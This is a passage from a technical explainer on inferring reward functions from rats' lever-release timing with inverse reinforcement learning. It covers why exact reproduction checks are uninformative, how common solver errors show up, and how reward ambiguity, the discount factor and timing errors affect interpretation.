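Many programs compute the action values by sweeping through the bins repeatedly, updating each bin from the current value of the next. The rat task has eleven bins, so eleven sweeps are always enough.

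One can also simulate trials instead of multiplying probabilities, but simulation adds sampling noise. Alyahyay and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials per condition when they predicted the effects of silencing neurons. With that many trials, a share of 0.54 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a simulated distribution would differ slightly from the recorded one even if the model were correct.

### The published match

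For each of their two recorded rats, Kalweit and colleagues computed a reward from the rat's trials, solved for the action values, applied the softmax, and plotted the result beside the recorded releases. The learned and real distributions were identical for both animals. They introduced the comparison as a way "to verify the correctness" of the reward, and concluded that the reward functions precisely explain when each rat let go. They used the same trials to compute the rewards and to test them.

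The same paper states earlier that the softmax policy derived from an IAVI reward is equivalent to the demonstrated behaviour, which it calls "arbitrary", and it cites the same group's 2020 paper for the proof. If the method can match arbitrary behaviour, it was bound to match the behaviour of these two rats.

The check is still useful in this study because NeuRL goes on to fit neural activity to the reward, and that step requires a reward that encodes the releases without loss. The comparison confirms that the inferred reward does this, but a reward can encode the releases perfectly without being the one that motivated the rat.

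### Why the match is certain

IAVI sets the reward difference in each bin, $d_t$, to the log-odds of release plus the discounted value of the next bin, $\gamma V_{t+1}$. The forward calculation subtracts the same value again:

$$Q_t(\text{release})-Q_t(\text{hold})=d_t-\gamma V_{t+1}=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

In the last bin $V_{t+1}$ is 0 in both directions, so the reward reproduces the recorded release probability. The value of that bin is therefore the same in both directions, so the release probability in the bin before it matches too, and so on back to the lever press. This argument holds for any release probabilities.

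Counting the free parameters leads to the same conclusion. The rat task has eleven release probabilities, and IAVI returns 22 rewards, two per bin. Only the difference between the two rewards in each bin affects behaviour, so there are eleven free parameters for eleven observations.

If we corrupt the 100-trial example by swapping the counts for bins 1 and 3, the imaginary rat lets go almost at once on 54 trials and releases in bin 3 on only 10, which no trained rat would do. IAVI still returns rewards for releasing of 0.264, −0.074, −0.294 and 0, with the opposite signs for holding, and these reproduce the corrupted distribution exactly. Random numbers typed in by hand would also pass the check, unless they gave a release probability of exactly 0 or 1, which no finite reward can produce.

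*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that, with the soft backup, the logarithm of the observed policy is itself a reward that reproduces the policy, so a perfect match doesn't require solving for a reward. In bin 1 this reward is log 0.10, or −2.303, for releasing and log 0.90, or −0.105, for holding. The exponentials of the two rewards add up to 1 in every bin. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so every bin has a value of 0 and the softmax returns the original probabilities. This reward is the table of release probabilities on a log scale, yet it passes the check as well as any other.

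Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit to data is not enough reason to believe a theory with free parameters. A reader also needs to know what the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those outcomes, and how likely other outcomes were in the first place. IAVI could have fitted almost any release distribution.

### Mistakes that the check can catch

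A correct program must reproduce the data, so any mismatch larger than rounding error points to a mistake. One easy mistake is to compute the reward with one backup and then use the other to compute the release distribution from that reward.

Suppose a researcher gives holding a reward of 0 in every bin and uses the hard backup to compute the rewards for releasing. For the 100-trial example these are −1.099, −0.288, 1.099 and 0. Run forwards with the hard backup, they reproduce the releases. Now suppose the researcher's forward solver comes from a maximum-entropy package and uses the soft backup:

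$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bin 4:}\quad & Q(\text{release})=0, & Q(\text{hold})&=0, & p&=0.50, & V&=0.693\\
\text{Bin 3:}\quad & Q(\text{release})=1.099, & Q(\text{hold})&=0.693, & p&=0.60, & V&=1.609\\
\text{Bin 2:}\quad & Q(\text{release})=-0.288, & Q(\text{hold})&=1.609, & p&=0.130, & V&=1.749\\
\text{Bin 1:}\quad & Q(\text{release})=-1.099, & Q(\text{hold})&=1.749, & p&=0.055 & &
\end{aligned}$$

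The soft backup gives every future bin a higher value, so the simulated rat overvalues holding and releases too late. The share of late trials rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Setting the reward for holding to 0 does not cause this error, because IAVI's zero-sum rewards would give exactly the same wrong predictions. The economists' rewards from the previous section need the soft backup, and running them forwards with the hard backup makes the rat release too early, with release probabilities of 0.16, 0.25, 0.86 and 0.50.

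Both conventions are in wide use. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common models of how behaviour relates to reward: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy. Boltzmann rationality applies a softmax to the optimal action values, so it uses the hard backup. Maximal causal entropy leads to the soft backup because it adds a term that encourages the policy to be as random as possible (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In bin 4 above, the extra 0.693 is the bonus for choosing between two equally good actions at random. Papers often describe both kinds of policy as "softmax" or "Boltzmann", so a researcher who combines code from two sources may not notice the difference.

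The table shows this error and three others, all with the same rewards. The last column gives the total variation distance from the recorded release distribution, which is the share of trials that would have to change bins to make the two distributions equal.

| Forward calculation | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings as the inverse step | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
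| Soft backup instead of hard | 0.055 | 0.130 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Discount factor 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Temperature 2 instead of 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| One simultaneous sweep instead of four | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Some programs divide the action values by a temperature before applying the softmax. A higher temperature makes choices more random, and IAVI assumes a temperature of 1. In the last row, the solver stops too early, after one sweep in which all bins update at once. The action values still equal the immediate rewards, so the simulated rat's choices don't take future rewards into account. Bin 4 is the same in every row because nothing follows it and its two rewards are equal, so checking only that bin would miss all four errors.

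Replacing zero probabilities with a small constant can also worsen the match between predicted and observed releases, even though each change looks negligible. If a rat never released the lever in any of the eight bins before the cue, and the software replaced each zero with 0.01, the forward calculation would predict early releases on 8% of trials. With a constant of 0.001, it would predict them on less than 1%. A smaller constant improves the match but makes the inferred rewards more extreme, which the reproduction check does not measure.

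In tasks where the animal can return to an earlier state, small mismatches are normal. On the Objectworld map, Kalweit and colleagues repeated the IAVI calculation until no reward changed by more than 0.0001, and they attribute the small remaining error to stopping at that threshold. In the lever task, the animal can't return to an earlier state, so stopping early can't explain a mismatch.

The check cannot detect a wrong assumption that is used both to infer the reward and to predict releases from it. A researcher who uses a discount factor of 0.5 for both gets a perfect match even if the rat does not discount at all. The same is true of the temperature, which *Efficient Inference* sets to 1 because the data cannot separate it from the scale of the rewards.

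If success and failure both have a value of 0, even the time of the cue makes no difference, because the IAVI equations don't depend on which release times earn sugar water. A researcher who put the cue two bins too early would compute the same rewards and see the same perfect match, and would notice the mistake only when trying to interpret the rewards.

### Measuring a mismatch

Total variation distance is easy to interpret. For a recorded distribution $P$ and a predicted distribution $\hat P$ it is

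$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_t\bigl|P(t)-\hat P(t)\bigr|$$

where the sum includes the late trials. In the example with the wrong backup, the predicted shares are 0.055, 0.123, 0.493, 0.164 and 0.164. The distance from the recorded shares is 0.149, so about 15 of the 100 trials are in the wrong place. Researchers should compute it from the shares of all trials. The release probabilities do not add up to 1, and a large error in a bin that few trials reach may hardly matter.

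The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much less probable the model makes the recorded releases, on average per trial, than a perfect description would:

$$D(P\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{\hat P(t)}$$

The divergence here is 0.069. It penalises a model heavily for giving a near-zero probability to something that happened, and becomes infinite if the model gives a probability of 0 to a bin that contains any releases. Its value also depends on the order of the two distributions, so a paper that reports it should state the order.

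Pearson's chi-squared test is one of two standard tests that compare a mismatch with the noise expected from a limited number of trials. It takes the squared difference between the recorded and predicted counts in each bin, divides it by the predicted count, and adds up the results. With the wrong backup the sum is 13.5, and a correct prediction would give a larger sum less than 1% of the time. The test is unreliable when predicted counts fall below about five, as they would in most of a well-trained rat's early bins.

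The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is also 0.149 here. For 100 trials, the usual 5% threshold is about 0.136. Alyahyay and colleagues used the two-sample form of this test in their analysis of error trials. The test suits exact release times better than binned ones, for which it is conservative. But exact times contain detail that a model with 0.2-second bins cannot predict, such as the shape of the sharp peak in reaction times after the cue.

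These tests are unsuitable for checking IAVI's own output. Their thresholds assume the prediction was made without the data, but IAVI has adjusted one number to each release probability. The tests are also too lenient: if the same proportions came from 50 trials instead of 100, the chi-squared sum would halve to 6.8 and the wrong backup would pass at the 5% level. Both sides of the comparison use the same recorded trials, so sampling error cannot explain any difference between the two sides. The only acceptable difference is one the size of rounding error, such as one in a million.

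Even if a prediction were exactly right, noise would make 100 new trials from the example rat differ from it by a total variation distance of about 0.07 on average. Total variation distance cannot be negative, so noise always looks like some mismatch, and a researcher needs this baseline to judge a reported value.

### The sampling error behind an exact match

An exact match can also make the rewards look more certain than they are. In bin 4 of the example, the rat released the lever on 9 of 18 trials, so the forward calculation returns 0.50 whatever the true release probability is. But a 95% confidence interval for that probability runs from about 0.29 to 0.71, or 0.9 either way in log-odds.

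How far this uncertainty spreads depends on how the method sets the undetermined number in each state. Suppose the true release probability in bin 4 is 0.71. Under IAVI's zero-sum split, the reward for releasing there should be 0.45 instead of 0, and the correction halves with each step back, to 0.22 in bin 3 and 0.06 in bin 1. If the method instead sets the reward for holding to 0, all four rewards for releasing should be 0.9 higher, so 18 trials at the end of the window can change the reward for releasing at the start of the hold.

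A bootstrap shows the combined effect of such errors. The researcher draws 100 trials at random, with replacement, from the 100 recorded ones, recomputes the release probabilities and the rewards, and repeats this a few thousand times. The researcher has to draw whole trials because, on a trial that ends in bin 3, the rat also held through bins 1 and 2.

The table shows one possible draw, with 8 late trials instead of 9. The last column gives approximate standard errors from large-sample formulas. A full bootstrap should give similar values.

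| Bin | Releases recorded | Releases in the draw | Reward from the record | Reward from the draw | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | −0.615 | −0.436 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | −0.418 | −0.460 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 54 | 51 | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.24 |

In the recorded data, releasing has a lower reward in bin 1 than in bin 2, but the order is reversed in the draw, even though no count changed by more than three. That difference is therefore too unreliable to support a theory, such as that letting go bothers the rat less as the cue approaches. The positive reward in bin 3 is much more reliable, because it is more than three standard errors above 0. Each draw reproduces its own release distribution exactly, so thousands of different reward functions would pass the check.

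The rewards for releasing in bin 3 are also biased upward across the draws. They average about 0.09 higher than in the record because any departure from an even choice in bin 4 raises bin 4's value.

The bootstrap is unreliable for bins with few or no releases. If a bin contains no releases, no draw will contain one there either, so the reward seems to have no uncertainty when it is the least certain of all. A bin with a single release will be empty in about 37% of draws, and the rewards from those draws depend on the constant that replaces the zero. According to *Efficient Inference*, flexible IRL methods generally lack valid confidence intervals. The paper provides a way to construct them, but the method assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability in every state, which is doubtful for early releases by a well-trained rat.

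The bootstrap also treats trials as independent. Alyahyay and colleagues recorded each rat in three or four sessions at least a week apart, and a rat may be thirstier or more distracted on some days than on others. Resampling whole sessions instead of single trials would account for this, but three or four sessions are too few for a reliable estimate.

Kalweit and colleagues say that IAVI needed more demonstrations than the neural network on Objectworld because it matches the recorded action frequencies exactly. With few trials, those frequencies vary a good deal by chance, and the reward reproduces that variation too.

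### When a match would be informative

A match with the data can support a reward function only if the reward could have failed to match. One way to ensure this is to give the reward fewer free numbers than there are release probabilities. The simple sugar-water reward has a single free number, $k$, and allows few distributions, so a good fit would have supported it. However, it did not fit. If its prediction of 0.90 for bin 4 were right, a rat would release on 9 or fewer of 18 trials in only about 2 of 100,000 experiments. Across the whole distribution, its total variation distance from the data is 0.27.

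Counting free numbers is only a rough guide to how strong the test is. A reward with ten free numbers for eleven bins could fail in principle, but it could fit nearly anything a rat might do. Roberts and Pashler's questions imply that the test's strength depends on how many plausible outcomes the model excludes, and whether there are enough trials to distinguish them from the outcomes it allows.

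The other way to test the reward is to predict new data, but more trials of the same task are a weak test. An IAVI reward reproduces the release probabilities of the trials it was inferred from, so it predicts the same probabilities for new trials as a table of the old ones would. A correct prediction therefore shows only that the rat's behaviour is consistent. If the prediction is wrong, either the rat has changed or the first sample was too small. The reward function can predict better than the table only when the task changes and the rat reaches bins it has never seen.

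## Why many different rewards fit the same releases

Many different rewards reproduce the same releases exactly but can lead to different predictions when the task changes. The table shows four sets of rewards for releasing the lever in the 100-trial example.

| Reward | Assumptions | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hard backup, discount factor 1, the two rewards in each bin add up to 0 | −0.615 | −0.418 | 0.549 | 0 |
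| B | Hard backup, discount factor 1, holding has reward 0 | −1.099 | −0.288 | 1.099 | 0 |
| C | Discount factor 0, holding has reward 0 | −2.197 | −1.386 | 1.099 | 0 |
| D | Soft backup, discount factor 1, holding has reward 0 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 1.792 | 0 |

A is IAVI's answer and D is the economists' version. Each set, run forwards under its own assumptions, gives the same release probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.75 and 0.50. All four sets make releasing more rewarding than holding in bin 3, but they disagree about the bins before the cue, where releasing has a negative reward under B and a positive one under D. The releases alone therefore cannot show whether this rat dislikes letting go early.

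The sign changes because of the backup rule. A rat that releases in bin 1 gives up the value of bin 2, which is 1.099 under B and 2.303 under D. The higher that value, the larger the reward for releasing in bin 1 must be to explain why the rat sometimes releases then.

Each reward in D is the logarithm of the ratio of a bin's releases to the 9 late trials, so D is the histogram on a log scale. The reward for releasing in bin 1 is positive only because the rat released the lever in that bin 10 times and was late 9 times. If the rat had been late on 20 more trials, with every other count unchanged, the rewards for bins 1 and 2 would be −1.065 and −0.477.

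### What the releases leave open

A and B differ by potential shaping, a change to the rewards that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. It gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, with 0 for the end of the trial, and changes the rewards to

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The added reward is the discounted potential of the state the rat enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. This lowers every action value in a state by $\Phi(s)$, so the difference between the values of releasing and holding stays the same, and so does the policy.

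Potentials of 0.484, −0.131, −0.549 and 0 turn reward A into reward B. In bin 2, for instance, the reward for holding becomes 0.418 − 0.549 + 0.131 = 0. Any other four potentials would give another reward that fits the same releases. The releases therefore leave one number per bin undetermined in the example, and eleven in the real task, as the rank result for IAVI's equations implies.

The releases also don't determine the overall scale of the rewards. If one rat's rewards are twice as large as another's, and its softmax temperature is too, the two rats will behave identically. So if a researcher infers larger rewards for rat 1 than for rat 2, rat 1 may care more about the outcomes or may choose less randomly, and the releases can't show which. For some purposes this doesn't matter. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that the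 Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any error in the temperature. Such an error multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The discount factor makes a larger difference. With the hard backup and a reward of 0 for holding, the reward for releasing is $1.099\gamma^2-2.197$ in bin 1 and $1.099\gamma-1.386$ in bin 2, and the rewards in bins 3 and 4 do not depend on $\gamma$. A discount factor of 1 gives B, a discount factor of 0 gives C, and every value in between fits the releases equally well. Economists have known about this problem since the 1990s. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) explain in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that choice probabilities alone cannot identify the discount factor, so most economic studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99.

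Finally, the releases give no reason to prefer the hard backup to the soft one, because B and D differ only in that choice and both fit perfectly.

### The theorems

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward that fits a soft-optimal agent, meaning one that follows a softmax policy and values the future by the soft backup. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and assign any value $v(s)$ at all to each state. For a given discount factor below 1, exactly one reward produces both that policy and those values:

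$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(s')\bigr]$$

The expectation averages over the possible next states. The observed policy therefore gives no information about the value function, and each choice of value function yields a different reward that fits the same releases.

To prove this, Cao and colleagues solve the decision process with the reward in the formula and show that its true values equal $v$. They look at the state where the true value exceeds $v$ by the most. The soft backup limits this excess to the discount factor $\gamma$ times an average of the excesses in later states. None of those is larger, so the excess is at most $\gamma$ times itself and cannot be positive. The same argument for the state with the largest shortfall rules out a shortfall. If every trial ends, as in the lever task, working back from the end gives the same result, even when $\gamma$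 is 1.

Setting $v$ to 0 everywhere gives the logarithm of the policy as the reward. Setting $v$ to 2.408, 2.303, 2.079 and 0.693 gives D. IAVI uses the hard backup, so $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ in the formula is replaced by the logarithm of a ratio, the action's probability divided by that of the most likely action in the same state. A and B both have this form, with different values of $v$ for the bins.

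Cao and colleagues also suggest that many IRL methods implicitly assume a myopic animal, because maximum-entropy IRL makes the probability of a sequence of actions proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In the lever task, however, that formula leads to D, while the explicitly myopic reward is C. A rat that acted only on D's immediate rewards would release in bin 1 with probability 0.53 instead of 0.10, so D does not describe a myopic rat.

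The ambiguity is much worse for an agent that always takes the best action, because raising the reward for that action by any amount would not change what the agent does. A softmax agent sometimes takes worse actions, and how often it does so shows the size of the gap between its action values. Potential shaping is therefore the only ambiguity left in its reward once the discount factor, temperature and backup rule are known.

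Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had proved essentially the same result for economists' models in 2002. Kang (2026) compares the two literatures in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* and states that two rewards give the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. According to Kang, behaviour shows which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows.

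*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later extended the result to Boltzmann-rational policies, which IAVI assumes, and to rewards that depend on the next state. Such rewards add another ambiguity when transitions are random, because different rewards with the same average produce the same behavior. Suppose the vibration comes half the times a rat holds. A rat that gets a reward of 2 if it comes and 0 if it doesn't will act like a rat that gets 1 either way. If the experimenter made the vibration rarer, the two rats would behave differently.

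*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards are unconstrained in situations that never occur. If a rat never held the lever as far as bin 4, a researcher could choose any rewards there.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that this ambiguity remains even with infinite data. They propose judging it by how the reward will be used. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer for that use. A researcher can use any of the four rewards above to simulate a rat in the original task, but not to determine what the rat likes.

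Some methods return a single reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use least squares to pick one of the rewards that fit, giving more weight to situations the agent meets often. They note that this selects a "canonical representative" and does not remove the ambiguity. IAVI's zero-sum split also selects one reward without removing the ambiguity.

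Kim and colleagues found an exception in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions. If the reward for each state and action stays the same throughout a task of fixed length, changes in behaviour as the end approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. This requires that the animal can reach every state from the start in the same number of steps, and that its possible action sequences divide its time among the states in enough different ways. The lever task fails the first condition because the rat reaches bin 3 after exactly two holds and bin 4 after exactly three.

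### Predictions for a changed task

The four rewards lead to different predictions when the 100-trial example is changed in either of two ways. In the first change, the experimenter locks the lever in bin 3, so the rat can only hold there. In the second, holding in bin 1 leads straight to bin 3, as if the cue came one bin early. The table shows the predicted release probability once the rat has learned the new rules.

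| Change | Bin predicted | Original | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release possible in bin 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Holding in bin 1 leads to bin 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.144 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.122 |

C gives the same release probabilities as before because its rat ignores the future. Using C therefore amounts to reusing the old table of those probabilities.

D redistributes the old histogram so that when one option disappears, the others keep their relative shares. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. With bin 3 locked, a rat still holding in bin 2 can release there, release in bin 4 or be late. The original counts for these outcomes were 18, 9 and 9, so the probability of release in bin 2 is 18/36, or 0.50. When the rat skips bin 2, the remaining counts are 10, 54, 9 and 9, which gives 10/82, or 0.122. The property may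 not hold for a rat, because one that had been waiting for the vibration might move all 54 of its bin 3 releases to bin 4 and release no more often in bin 2.

A and B agree when bin 3 is locked. The rewards added by potential shaping depend only on the state the rat leaves and the state it enters. Locking the lever removes an action but doesn't change where the remaining actions lead, so the added rewards still cancel.

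When the rat skips bin 2, they no longer cancel. Under A, the rat misses the reward of 0.418 for holding in bin 2, so holding in bin 1 is worth less and the rat lets go more often. Under B, holding in bin 2 has no reward, so the rat loses nothing by skipping it.

Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with simulated robots that shows how much this can matter. In 2018, Fu and colleagues compared two ways of training a four-legged "ant", then disabled two of its legs. One method's training signal had the original body's dynamics mixed into it, and the ant trained on it failed completely. The other method tried to separate the reward from the shaping term, and with that reward the ant developed a new crawling gait.

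Some predictions are the same for every potential. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a result by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki that if a change adds a known amount to the payoff, an arbitrary choice of anchor does not bias the prediction. Adding 1 to the reward for releasing in bin 3 lowers the release probability in bin 2 to 0.084 under both A and B. The discount factor and the backup rule still matter, since C gives 0.20 and D gives 0.098. This result is hard to apply to a rat because nobody knows how much extra sugar water adds exactly 1 to the reward.

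### Fixing one reward by assumption

Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming the reward of one action, called the anchor. Once the researcher has set the discount factor and the backup rule, the anchor's reward determines all the others. In Kang's example, a model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. A new engine has a price, so the researcher can put its cost into the model without estimating it.

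No outside measure fixes the reward for holding a lever, and it isn't clear that holding is a better anchor than releasing early, for which the experimenter gives nothing. If a researcher starts from B and sets the reward for releasing in bins 1 and 2 to 0, the rewards for holding in those bins become 0.811 and 0.288. The new rewards predict the same behaviour as B, but they describe a rat that likes to hold instead of one that dislikes releasing early.

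Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which choice probabilities the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because the anchor is harmless for describing behaviour in the original task but accounts for the whole difference between 0.144 and 0.100 in the version where the rat skips bin 2.

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) warns that a parameter may look identified only because of the normalisation. Percentage changes are especially risky because the zero point is arbitrary, which is also why 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Under D, for example, releasing in bin 3 is 2.6 times as rewarding as releasing in bin 2, but under A and B the ratio is negative. The paper considers predictions about observable quantities, such as choice probabilities, to be the safest,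 though even these can depend on the anchor when the task changes.

IAVI's zero-sum split is also an assumption of this kind. Rawat and Rust mention a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues, who replace the anchor with a policy whose expected reward is known to be 0 in every state. The zero-sum split is the case where that policy is to hold or release with equal probability. It assumes that a rat behaving this way would earn zero reward on average in every bin, and there is no obvious biological reason why that should be true.

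Another possible assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. Fu and colleagues' method relies on this, and Kang shows that the method can then identify the reward if transitions are deterministic, the states connect in the right way and training reaches an exact solution.

For the 100-trial example, the assumption would mean treating success and failure as states with their own rewards. With the hard backup and a discount factor of 1, the solution is then unique, apart from constants that cannot affect any choice, but it is implausible. Because the rat chose success and failure equally often in bin 4, the two must have the same reward, which makes the sugar water worthless. Being in bin 4 must also carry a penalty of 1.099 to explain why the rat usually let go in bin 3.

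### Watching the same animal under different conditions

A second set of observations can replace some of these assumptions, because it rules out rewards that fit only the first set. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies produced by the same reward together identify it up to a constant if their environments differ enough or their discount factors differ.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps explain when data from two environments fail to identify the reward. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the original reward into the same new reward, we cannot use the data from both environments to distinguish the original reward from the new one.

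This makes it possible to count how much each change to the lever task would add, assuming the discount factor and backup rule are known. Locking the lever in bin 3 would add nothing, because every potential would still work. If holding in bin 1 led to bin 3, only potentials with the same number for bins 2 and 3 would still work, leaving three numbers undetermined instead of four. Making holding in bin 2 lead to bin 4 would require the same number for bins 3 and 4, and closing the response window after bin 3 would fix the number for bin 4 at 0. Together, these versions would leave only the number for bin 1 undetermined, which doesn't affect the rat's choices because every trial starts in bin 1 and no action leads back to it.

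Observing releases under two known discount factors would achieve the same in one step, but an experimenter cannot set a rat's discount factor, and two rats that discount differently probably have different rewards too.

The method also depends on the reward staying the same when the task changes. In the example, holding in bin 1 must have the same reward whether it leads to bin 2 or bin 3. This may fail if the early cue startles the rat, or if the rat dislikes the total time spent waiting.

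Even when the reward is identifiable in principle, the estimate can be poor. Cao and colleagues point out that its stability depends on how much the two environments' equations differ. With the hard backup and a discount factor of 1, the change in the log-odds of release in bin 1 when the rat skips bin 2 equals the reward for holding in bin 2. This reward is 0.418 under A and 0 under B. With 100 trials of each version, the standard error of the change is about 0.44, which is too large to distinguish A from B. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,900 trials of each version, far more than rat 1's 104.

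A researcher may not need to identify the whole reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof by Rolland and colleagues that a partially identified reward can still give correct predictions in a new environment if the observed environments differ enough from one another.

### Estimating the discount factor

Estimating the discount factor requires information beyond the releases. Zheng (2023), in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with a child who first picks a marshmallow or a pretzel stick, then either eats one at once or waits 15 minutes for two. The first choice reflects the child's taste, while the second is informative about patience because two treats are presumably better than one. The lever task has no such comparison, since the rat can never wait longer for a bigger drink.

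Economists look for assumptions about rewards that can help identify the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that it can be enough to know that two particular combinations of state and action have the same reward, though this generally leaves a list of possible discount factors instead of a single one.

In the lever task, a researcher might assume that releasing in bin 1 is exactly as unpleasant as releasing in bin 2. With the hard backup and a reward of 0 for holding, no discount factor between 0 and 1 makes this assumption fit the 100-trial example. But the mismatch is only about two standard errors, so it might be due to chance.

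Hao and colleagues use weaker assumptions, such as that a farmer's payoff from a crop rises with its market profitability. They applied these assumptions to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who sometimes rotated their crops and sometimes planted corn twice in a row, the discount factor had to lie between 0.681 and 0.848. This is well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99, but they note that other studies that estimate the discount factor often find low values too.

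A similar assumption for the rat would be that releasing before the cue never has a positive reward. With the soft backup and a reward of 0 for holding, the reward for releasing in bin 2 is $0.693(\gamma^2+2\gamma-2)$, which is positive whenever the discount factor is above about 0.73. The assumption therefore rules out D and every other discount factor above that limit. At 0.73 per bin, a drink one second away would be worth only about a fifth as much as a drink now, which seems very impatient for an animal that has learned to hold a lever for 1.6 seconds. With the hard backup, the same assumption rules out no discount factor, so the limit depends partly on the choice of backup rule.

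Zheng studied wild vervet monkeys foraging at a set of feeding platforms. In the model, a monkey's reward depended on the type of food it got and the distance it travelled. Zheng used maximum-entropy IRL to estimate the weights of these features and the discount factor together. Zheng knew of only one earlier project that had estimated both, by Giwa and Lee, and the thesis corrects several errors in that project's formulas.

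Monkeys foraging alone were farsighted and valued only their preferred food. When two monkeys competed, they valued immediate rewards much as they did alone, but how they valued future rewards depended on their social rank.

Zheng could estimate a discount factor because the reward had only a few free weights, but in IAVI the reward at each state can vary freely enough to compensate for any discount factor. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the features are well chosen. A monkey that goes to the nearest platform first may dislike walking or may be impatient. A model can distinguish these explanations only if the platforms are laid out so that the two would lead to different choices. Zheng also found that the measure of fit is neither concave nor convex, so a search for the best discount factor can get stuck at a value that isn't the best.

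Competition makes a monkey's choices harder to interpret. A low-ranking monkey may take the nearest food because it discounts the future, or because a rival is likely to take whatever it leaves. Zheng tried to account for this by including the competitor's likely actions in the transition probabilities. These were estimated either from the recorded choices or from a model of how the monkeys reason about each other. If either method underestimated the risk of losing food, the monkey would look more impatient than it was.

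## When the assumptions about the animal are wrong

An IRL method explains each release by what the rat wants and how it turns those wants into actions. The researcher fixes the second part in advance, and any error in it distorts the inferred rewards. This problem is separate from the ambiguity in the previous section, which remains even if the rat does choose by softmax. A rat may misjudge time, need a moment to move its paw, lose interest on some trials or misunderstand the task. The softmax model includes none of these, so their effects appear in the inferred rewards as likes and dislikes that the rat doesn't have.

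### A rat that misjudges time

When the cue always comes after 1.6 seconds, a rat can ignore the vibration and rely on its sense of time, which is imprecise. In interval-timing experiments, where animals learn to respond after a set time, the spread of their responses grows roughly in proportion to that time. John Gibbon based an influential theory of animal timing on this pattern in 1977.

Suppose a rat wants only the sugar water. It aims to release the lever 1.9 seconds after pressing it, in the middle of the response window, and its timing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15% of that time, or 0.285 seconds. It succeeds on 71% of trials, releases too early on about 15% and releases too late on about 15%. The table shows the rewards for releasing that would be inferred from this behaviour with a discount factor of 1.

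| Time since press (s) | Phase | Release distribution | Release probability | IAVI reward | Economists' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2–1.4 | before the cue | 0.033 | 0.033 | −1.01 | −1.50 |
| 1.4–1.6 | before the cue | 0.107 | 0.111 | −0.71 | −0.32 |
| 1.6–1.8 | response window | 0.217 | 0.254 | −0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1.8–2.0 | response window | 0.274 | 0.431 | −0.04 | 0.63 |
| 2.0–2.2 | response window | 0.217 | 0.597 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

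This rat values the drink equally in all three bins of the response window, but neither method assigns equal rewards to those bins. Both methods also make a release at 1.5 seconds more attractive than one at 1.3 seconds, although the rat intended neither release and neither earns anything. The economists' rewards peak at the time the rat was aiming for and fall off on either side, following the distribution of its timing errors on a logarithmic scale.

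The mistake matters if the experimenter moves the cue to 0.8 seconds. The rat would then aim for 1.1 seconds with a smaller error, and its success rate would rise to 93%. Either set of rewards, assigned to the same bins relative to the cue, would still predict 71%.

Alyahyay and colleagues made the lever's vibration cue harder to time by randomly delaying it by 0.6 or 1.6 seconds. Their rats did better on the long trials, whereas timing errors alone would have made them do worse. Two delays only partly solve the problem, though, because a rat that has felt no vibration by 0.6 seconds can still time the cue at 1.6. A delay that made the cue equally likely at every moment would prevent this.

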